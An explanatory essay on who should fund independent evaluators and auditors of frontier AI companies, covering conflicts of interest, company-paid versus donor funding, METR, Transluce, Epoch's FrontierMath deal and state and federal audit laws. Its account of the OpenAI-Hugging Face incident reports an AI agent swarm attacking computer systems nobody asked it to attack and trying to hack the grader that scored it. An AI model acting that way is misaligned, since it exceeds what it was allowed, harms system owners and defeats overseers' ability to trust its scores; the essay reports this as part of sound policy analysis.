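# Who should pay for independent scrutiny of AI companies

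## Who watches frontier AI companies, and who pays them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders know much less about these models than the companies' staff do. Each company holds the training records, its own test results and the logs of what went wrong, and it has reasons, some of them fair, to keep these private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more documents cannot close this gap. Many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and other industries have a poor record of checking their own work.

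Customers, insurers, governments and the public rely on outside bodies to examine frontier AI companies and report on them. These bodies, called watchdogs here, include evaluators, auditors and news organisations. They need money for skilled staff, computing power and time. Much of the money available comes from the companies or their shareholders, so the payer often has an interest in the result. Alternatives under discussion include donations, voluntary industry pools, a compulsory charge on the companies, public money and insurance. Some people defend payment by the companies, provided that strict rules govern it.

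### Three kinds of watchdog

An evaluator tests AI models or a company's safety practices and reports its findings, such as what a model did or can do under stated conditions. One prominent evaluator is METR, a nonprofit research group. In August 2026 it published an investigation of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds that the agents tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance.

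An auditor checks a company against a stated standard and issues a formal conclusion. For example, Illinois bill SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the bill's section on safety frameworks (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Among other things, that section requires developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor decides whether the company met the requirements, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

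The two overlap in practice. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing to include both checking a company's claims and evaluating its systems against standards, and many organisations do some of each.

News organisations publish accounts for general readers. A typical example is *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), from the US public broadcaster NPR. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR compared that promise with the pilot programme OpenAI announced two months later and judged the programme much more restrictive. Reporters don't need a contract with the company to write such a story, and they usually get no inside access.

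### Independence in fact and in appearance

Arguments about funding often switch between two meanings of "independent". A watchdog is independent in fact if its ties to the company it examines do not alter its findings, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would believe that they do not. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives the watchdog a reason to favour or harm the company. It immediately makes the watchdog appear less independent, whether or not it alters the findings.

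METR is plausibly independent in fact without appearing independent. It says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, but Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics attacked it anyway. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi reports no sign that any of these ties changed a finding. But outsiders can't directly observe independence in fact, and a reader who distrusts the investigators has little reason to trust their report.

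The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman illustrates the reverse case with an invented family in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Andy and his sister Ann start an AI company with money invested by their father. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation on a grant from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares equal to those he gave up. Andy also worries that a lukewarm report will lose him future evaluations, and he writes a favourable one. On paper, he holds no shares in the company, takes no pay from it and lives on charitable money.

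Bak-Coleman uses the story to criticise AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an AI evaluation independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wrote the standard. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), it covers access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict). As Bak-Coleman reads it, the employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and the rules let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The family in the story is fictional, so the story shows only that such a case could arise.

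People may ignore the warning in a sound report if the body that wrote it looks compromised. But they act on a slanted report from a body that looks clean, because they have no particular reason to check it. A funding rule that only improves appearances could make this second problem worse.

### How money can act on a finding

A funder can shape a finding without asking for a particular result if it also chooses the examiner. A company that picks its own examiner can pass over strict ones, and the examiners know this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' published safety policies, gave OpenAI 25% on having third parties replicate its evaluations. OpenAI's policy let the company decide whether any outside testing took place. It provided for such testing only "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available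 and feasible".

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most third-party evaluations so far have given the evaluator no access to a developer's live internal systems. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides, and its findings mostly cover one system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it in any way that mattered. The best current practice reaches level one, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An honest evaluator who can test only the public version of a model can therefore miss what is happening inside the company.

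When a developer gives outside evaluators access, it usually does so under a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues point out that readers often cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. They do want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, but without influence over the conclusions. In practice, a company can send factual corrections and attempts to change the conclusions in the same marked-up draft. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report disclose six things: who the auditor was, the scope, the methods, the resources and access provided, how the parties protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. A company can also affect how many people notice a report without changing its text. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, observes that developers boost some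 results by featuring them in their system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside a new model to describe its tests and risks.

Survival matters as well. An evaluator that one funder could close has a reason to please that funder even if the two never discuss a finding. Short grants create a milder form of the same weakness. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation capacity in Africa, found that single projects at two organisations, Sunbird and Lelapa, produced high-quality evaluations. Project money did not by itself give anyone the means to retest models after each update or to build up expertise over years. The study found no body on the continent with all three of the things it considers necessary, which are dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. (Kenya's AI safety institute had the last two.)

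Finally, there are the staff. An evaluator may hope for a job at the company, may have come from one, or may own its shares. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces such careers through the AI Evaluator Forum's members. The chief executive of one of them, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and also ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. AI companies and safety officials reply, in Curi's report, that the field has always been small and close-knit and that people from the companies are well suited to judge what models can do. Both points seem right, which is why Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles, in either direction, instead of a ban. (Several of those authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI systems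 themselves, so they have a stake in the answer too.)

One common remedy is a firewall, meaning rules that stop a funder from choosing, shaping, seeing early or blocking the work it funds. A good firewall limits this direct control, but it does much less about a grantee's desire to win next year's grant, and nothing about a grantee employee's hope of working at the company some day.

### The funding models

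Under the company-pays model, a company chooses and pays its own evaluator or auditor. The other arrangements try to separate paying from choosing to some degree. A pooled fund is a separate body that holds money from several companies and decides what work to pay for. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one called the AI Assessment Fund, arguing that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small. A levy is a charge that companies must pay by law. Governments can also do the testing themselves. In May 2026, the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

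| Who pays | Who chooses the watchdog | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company examined | The company | The external auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Donors | Donors choose whom to fund; the company chooses whom to let in | Many members of the AI Evaluator Forum |
| Several companies, through a pooled fund | The body that runs the fund | The proposed AI Assessment Fund |
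| Companies, through a levy | A body that the law names | In finance, the fee on US listed companies that supports the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors |
| Taxpayers | A government agency | The US agreements on testing before release |
| Insurers | The insurer | A proposal by Brundage and colleagues that insurers help pay for checks on the quality of AI audits |

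The middle column is simplified, because a company can refuse access to any watchdog, no matter who chose it or who pays it, unless a law compels access. Every model in the table therefore leaves the company some power over who examines it.

### What 75 system cards reveal about the current mix

The most direct evidence on who evaluates frontier models today comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models and traces each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Companies ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Other organisations ran about 166, or a little over two per card.

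The same few outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and in some cases the developer funds the evaluator that helps assess it. The evaluators' money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. One analysis found this clustering significantly greater than chance allocation would produce. The concentration matters particularly for the survival problem. If three evaluators share a funder, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a change in that funder's priorities could affect all three at once.

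The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It misses evaluations that a company commissioned but left out of its system card, and donors whom nobody named. It is hard to say which way this biases the 68% figure. Companies might omit unflattering outside reports, which would make outside work look rarer than it is, or they might omit many routine internal tests, which would make it look more common. Leicht's point about what developers choose to feature applies fully here, since the companies wrote the documents in the sample. A count of evaluations also doesn't measure their depth.

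*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a related ICML study, compared 186 reports that developers released with 248 outside sources, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. System cards are therefore a poor guide to how much outside work on AI exists, though they are better for identifying the outside work that companies cite when they release a model, which is the work most likely to affect the release.

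### September 2026

The question of payment became urgent within about three weeks. In September 2026 Amodei published the essay that described the Hugging Face incident, and argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. The first was for every frontier AI company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The other two were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit. Elon Musk also backed a slowdown, but suggested that American and Chinese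 companies review each other's models. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

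*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Demand for evaluators had jumped, but some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing ones too close to the companies. In early December the six signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Because the companies will hire the auditors themselves, the largest new source of demand for outside scrutiny follows the company-pays model for now.

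## The case for letting the company pay under rules

A frontier AI company creates the risk and collects the revenue, so defenders of the company-pays model say it should also pay for the checks, much as a factory pays for tests of its own emissions. If charities or taxpayers pay instead, they are subsidising the company.

Defenders also doubt that anyone else can afford it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Compare Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and tests models. The largest donation listed on Epoch AI's *Funders* page is $22.7 million, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Anthropic's share alone averages $200 million a year, almost nine times that. (The comparison is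 rough, because money for building capacity isn't the same as money for finished evaluations.)

That leaves the worry that a paid evaluator will please its client. The usual answer is that an evaluator's business depends on its reputation. Insurers and customers will ignore a clean report from a firm known to be lenient, so a company that wants credit for being safe should hire a strict one. This seems right for a company that wants outsiders to believe the report. It fails for a company that only needs a signature to satisfy a legal requirement, which is why most defenders of the model also want government to license the evaluators.

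A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier AI companies, describes three kinds of work that outside assessors do for its members. They confirm a company's own results, for example by rerunning a test on which a model came out just under a danger threshold. They probe a model with methods of their own choosing, which can include attacks on its safeguards. And they supplement the company's staff where it lacks expertise or enough people. Payment by the company causes little trouble in this last case, because the company is buying help, but it matters a great deal when the assessor is supposed to confirm the company's claims. One firm could both supplement a company's staff and confirm its claims, and a reader who sees the firm's name in a system card may not know which it did.

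The Forum says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A company's staff probably know best when a test will be informative, but they also know when the results will embarrass the company. The Forum also says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that no technical standards exist for testing their capabilities. The shortage of assessors supports the case for company funding, since somebody has to pay to create more of them, but it weakens any argument that relies on competition between them.

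### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield offers the most developed version of the case, which she calls "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes the idea but summarizes it fairly. The government would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license private regulators to secure them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business while the government held them to the safety standard.

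Suppose the government sets a ceiling on how often a model may help a user attack a computer network. One private regulator might test models before release, and another might monitor how customers use them. The government doesn't need to know which approach is better, as long as it can tell whether each regulator's clients stay under the ceiling. This appeals to Hadfield and her allies, who think legislators understand these systems less well than the companies do and that rules fixed in advance go out of date. Dean Ball, who compares the scheme to bank supervision, has argued for a version called "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. The licensed bodies in such laws are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

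An IVO has to satisfy both the developer that pays it and the government that can shut it down, whereas an evaluator that a company simply hires has to satisfy only the company. The scheme works only if the IVO fears the government more than the developer. So a defender of regulatory markets can accept that the fee creates a conflict of interest and still think the arrangement is sound. Most of the disagreement is about whether governments can spot an IVO that is too lenient.

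### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest company-pays agreement on record, between Anthropic and Accenture, is not yet subject to anything like a licence. On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic named Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will evaluate and "red-team" Anthropic's models (deliberately attack them to find faults), assess their alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and test the safeguards against misuse.

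The new part of Anthropic's proposal is the access it would give embedded evaluators. They would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. This would let them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, find its blind spots, report incidents and tell the public more about benefits and risks. Anthropic admitted that many details were unsettled, and no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report what they find.

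Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be preferable, and that it was paying because neither existed. So Anthropic is defending direct payment as a stopgap, which is a weaker position than Hadfield's. That position is reasonable if the alternative in September 2026 was no embedded evaluator, but a stopgap can last. By 2031 Accenture may have invested $1 billion in a business whose natural customers are a handful of frontier AI companies, which would give it its own reasons to want direct payment to continue.

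Accenture has other ties to Anthropic besides the fee, and they may be more important. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two firms were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Anthropic's model, Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other businesses adopt the model that its evaluators will examine, and a damning report could reduce that income. This conflict would remain even if a government paid for the evaluation.

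A global consulting firm like Accenture can lose one evaluation contract and carry on, whereas a small nonprofit may not survive the loss of its main funder. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. Both points bear on whether Accenture can be independent in fact, but they do very little to make it appear independent.

### FrontierMath

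An older case shows what can go wrong when a company pays and the rules are poor. FrontierMath is a benchmark that measures what AI models can do using original and very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI commissioned it from Epoch AI, but Epoch did not mention this when it published the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch acknowledged it on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known who was paying.

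OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had promised Epoch not to train models on them, but only verbally. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI may well have kept its promise, but outsiders had no way to check. They were being asked to trust a score reported by the company that had paid for the test and had most of the answers.

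Epoch's changes included withholding from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, so that it could compare a model's results on those with its results on the rest. It also promised openness about future deals, and its funding page now commits it to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge, so that donors don't subsidise its corporate partners.

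It still works for the companies. The page lists three jobs for OpenAI: developing FrontierMath in 2024/25, and in 2026 an audit of the FrontierMath data and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems. Google DeepMind engaged Epoch in 2026 to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, and xAI had models evaluated in 2025. Anthropic appears once, for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024. Epoch says that it relies mainly on donors. The page gives dollar amounts for most donations but none for the company work, so a reader can see that OpenAI is a repeat client and can't see how much Epoch would lose without it. (Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which it discloses.)

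Defenders of company payment can claim this case as partial support. The worst features were the secrecy and the access to solutions, and Epoch changed both while still taking OpenAI's money. The threat to its reputation pushed Epoch to act, as the theory predicts. But that threat arose only once the facts were public, and a contract term kept them hidden for the first several weeks. This is a good reason to require disclosure by law instead of leaving it to each evaluator's bargaining power.

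### What the laws and bills require

Three states enacted laws on AI auditing in 2026, and members of Congress produced two federal texts. All of them leave the choice of auditor to the company.

| Law or bill | Is an audit compulsory? | Who approves auditors | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed 9 September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency | The company | The company may, at market rates |
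| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No licensing body | The developer | The developer |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted 2026 | No, a pilot until March 2031 | Department of Consumer Protection | The company, from up to five approved bodies | The act does not say |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The developer | The developer |
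| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Department of Commerce | The developer | The developer |

California explicitly lets an IVO take money from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state must also consider whether an IVO depends on the company in its operations or management. By 2028 the state must have procedures for suspending an IVO, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity. Each year an IVO must report changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

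A company can ignore all this, because SB 813 obliges nobody to hire an IVO. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the amendments, shows that earlier versions offered an incentive: courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The signed law treats an audit only as relevant evidence. I think the legislature faced a dilemma, because a strong legal shield makes companies want the easiest certificate they can find, but without that shield they have little reason to buy a certificate at all.

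Illinois did the reverse and made the audit compulsory without licensing the auditors. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), says the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and have demonstrated technical expertise in AI safety. Another firm's summary, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. On that wording, Accenture's joint business with Anthropic could be a problem if Accenture wanted to do Anthropic's Illinois audit.

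Connecticut's pilot is small but has the most detailed rules on losing approval. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with metrics and targets, and the state decides whether to approve the applicant. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as setting the risk standards, but the act is looser than that. The commissioner can later revoke approval if the verification process proves ineffective or misleading, or if a material weakness in the IVO's methods leads to a verified model causing the kind of harm the IVO was meant to guard against. A company can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury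 or property damage, but not when the state brings an enforcement action.

The federal texts would require developers to hire IVOs and require the IVOs to be licensed. The June draft required large developers to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether the developers followed them, according to the sponsors' summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Kalkar and colleagues note that the draft also gave IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the ordinary penalties for careless work. The FRONTIER Act, which succeeded that draft in July, would have an Under Secretary of Commerce license and oversee the IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would also stop states from passing new laws on third-party auditing, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its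 implementing office* points out. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

The main objection to all five is that companies will shop around for the least demanding auditor. Bans on result-based fees don't prevent this, because a company can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again the next year. AI Frontiers says that letting developers select and pay their certifiers is a key design flaw, and favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Critics often cite credit ratings, where the issuer of a bond pays the agency that rates it.

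Supporters of licensing think it deals with this. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations and letting the government revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". Policy Gradients, a policy publication that also backs the bill, adds that the Department of Commerce would set minimum technical qualifications and require IVOs to be institutionally independent of their clients. An auditor that could lose its licence has a good reason to turn down a client who wants a lenient audit.

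How well this works depends on how quickly bad work shows. If an IVO keeps approving models that leak personal data, complaints will pile up and the government can act. But the federal texts are mainly about catastrophic risks, and catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO and a careful one could have identical records for years. The first evidence of carelessness might be the disaster that the scheme was supposed to prevent. The government would therefore have to inspect the IVOs' work before any harm occurs, by repeating some of their tests or reading their files. A licence also sets only a minimum standard, so companies can still shop among the IVOs that meet it.

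Revoking a licence is even harder when few verifiers have one. Connecticut will approve at most five IVOs, and if one of them verified most of the participating models, the state would hesitate to revoke its licence.

Inspection costs money as well, and the laws make little provision for funding it. Connecticut's department must run its pilot "within available appropriations". Earlier versions of SB 813 would have let California charge IVOs and applicants fees to cover the cost of supervising them, but the signed text does not. Even if companies pay for scrutiny under rules, someone else still has to pay for enforcing those rules.

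## The case for refusing company money and living on donations

An evaluator can avoid many of these arguments about fees and licences by taking no money from the companies. METR, the clearest example, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Wealthy people often give through a charitable fund that holds their money and sends it where they advise. Without the words "at the direction of", an employee's gift could arrive under the fund's name.

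METR gets its money from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, from individuals, and from pooled funds that combine many people's donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also supports it. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

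METR does accept free use of the companies' models, in amounts it calls significant. Some of this is hard to object to, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and a food inspector doesn't pay for samples. But METR also uses the free access for its own research and engineering, which is closer to a gift, since METR would otherwise have to buy that access.

METR explained why it refuses payment from companies in an appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum. Part of its job is to judge companies' arguments that their models are safe. These arguments are getting more complicated and depend on details of how a company trained a model, so most readers can't check METR's judgement and have to decide whether to trust it. METR also says independent money lets it choose the research it finds most promising and helps keep that research accurate.

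The rule used to be looser. In the same appeal, METR was open to gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It admitted that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". By March 2026, it told Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it was refusing money from company executives and from "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and in practice had been stricter still. It now refuses gifts from all AI company employees. In February 2026 Anthropic had offered to let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, so METR gave up employee donations at about the time employees had more money to give.

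METR is small next to the companies it examines. Its 2024 tax filing, on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page, shows revenue of $13.6 million, 99.7% of it from contributions and none from selling services. It spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay, and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough to cover roughly eight more months at that rate. METR has grown since, but its 2024 spending was about 4% of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to spend on embedded evaluation.

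### Gifts from people who own shares

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and investigates incidents, accepts money that METR would turn down. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were all unrestricted gifts, and no AI company gave Transluce money directly.

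A client that pays an evaluator a fee says what it wants tested, is owed a result, and can take its next job elsewhere. An unrestricted gift doesn't oblige the evaluator to do any particular work. Transluce could spend an Anthropic employee's gift on testing Anthropic's models, on software or on rent, and the donor would have no contractual grounds to object if the work was unwelcome. Transluce also refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. Donors therefore lack the most direct way a paying company can shape a report.

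The donor's shares can still create a conflict of interest. Suppose an employee owns $20 million of Anthropic shares and gives an evaluator $500,000. If a damning report lowered the value of the shares by 5%, the donor would lose $1 million, twice the size of the gift. The donor may want tough scrutiny and may never comment on the report, but the evaluator's staff can work out the same loss. Next year's gift would also come from those shares, so the evaluator's income would tend to rise and fall with the value of the company it examines.

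Donors can also have an interest in harsh findings. An Anthropic shareholder, for example, might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI. To account for this, Transluce's policy is to disclose, when it publishes an evaluation, any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, and those competitors' employees.

Readers could judge the 32% better if they knew how many people gave it and how much came from former employees. The policy gives only the total. Losing one donor would be a disaster if that person had given all of it, but hardly noticeable if eighty people had. Transluce counts someone as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave the money, so a person who left Anthropic last month with all their shares would be an ordinary donor. METR's rule also refers to employees and may have the same gap.

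### From investors to charities to evaluators

Bak-Coleman, who used an invented family to show how an evaluator could meet AEF-1 and still be compromised, had earlier made a broader argument. After the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter asking frontier AI companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", Bak-Coleman asked on 28 November 2026 whether the Forum's own members qualify.

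Bak-Coleman points to billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up or support organisations calling themselves independent evaluators. Staff move freely among the companies, the charities and the evaluators. An evaluator that takes no money from a company may therefore still depend on people whose wealth depends on that company. Bak-Coleman doubts that placing a nonprofit between the company and the evaluator removes the influence, and compares the arrangement to an imaginary one that few people would trust, in which the companies are BP and Shell, the charity in the middle is named "Carboniferous Giving", and the evaluators are called "Cleaner Futures".

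Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest. In its policy, METR tells staff to imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and to ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks the whole structure fails this test, whatever the individuals intend.

This is mainly an argument about the appearance of independence. The essay doesn't identify any finding that someone changed, and Bak-Coleman says the point is about structure and legitimacy. The oil comparison is also imperfect. An oil company's charity would presumably want to hear that oil is safe, whereas many of these donors began funding the field because they feared AI was dangerous. They might be biased, but the direction is harder to guess.

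The links are easiest to trace through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money has come mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, it gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI later brought in to analyse the Hugging Face incident. The grants Epoch AI lists from Coefficient since June 2022 total about $47.8 million. Coefficient is also a principal supporter of FAR.AI, a safety research group, which announced more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

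Coefficient has close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. He later led work on the version of the safety policy that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Moskovitz and Tuna also owned part of the company. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* page, a weaker source than the others here, they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025.

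Bak-Coleman expected people to raise transfers of this kind in reply. After a transfer, the couple can no longer get personally richer from those shares. But if the nonprofit keeps the shares and uses them to pay for grants, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's value, which could matter more to an evaluator than the couple's personal wealth.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to disclose family, partners, close friends and former employers who might pose a conflict, and the legal team can recommend that they step aside. The policy also restricts which shares staff may trade. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter essay, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants,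 but claimed that no mechanism existed to prevent it. That claim goes too far, given the recusal rules. But the policy's public summary covers the staff's interests and leaves out the donors' shares, which are the subject of Bak-Coleman's argument.

In the Hugging Face case, any bias from those shares would have run against OpenAI. A charity whose founders had invested in Anthropic was helping to fund Redwood, which investigated Anthropic's main rival. Smith reports no sign that this affected Redwood's analysis.

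METR does not name Coefficient among its supporters, but Bak-Coleman's chain reaches it by other routes. METR takes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR's ban covers employees but doesn't mention investors. METR also receives money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and from the Astralis Foundation, and Transformer expects both organisations to attract gifts from Anthropic employees. If an employee gave to a pooled fund and its managers chose METR, the employee wouldn't have directed the gift. A strict reading of "made by" would still exclude the money, but METR would need to know whose money it was to apply that reading.

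### Colleagues, spouses and friends

Some ties don't involve money, such as the marriage and the job move that Curi reported at METR. Critics also point to the closeness of METR's people to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where donations do the most good. Many early funders of AI safety belonged to the movement, as did many of the people they funded. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of its conferences in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

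The evaluators also have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. METR discloses that it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it promises to disclose in each assessment any conflict it could not remove.

Karnofsky has described how these friendships could lead to funding. In a post quoted by Transformer, he wrote that many Anthropic employees socialize in AI safety circles and could end up giving heavily to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's February policy recommends that companies commission such reviews from outside bodies, and it requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit that lived on these donations might technically meet that requirement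 by owning no Anthropic shares.

### How good are the replies?

People usually defend the personal ties by saying that the field is small and has few experts, which is largely true. METR says it has to compete with AI companies for staff, and the highest pay it reported for anyone in 2024 was $243,560. But the shortage of experts only explains why an evaluator might hire a former Anthropic employee. An evaluator doesn't need a funder with Anthropic shares to know how to test a model, so this defence doesn't answer the financial half of Bak-Coleman's argument.

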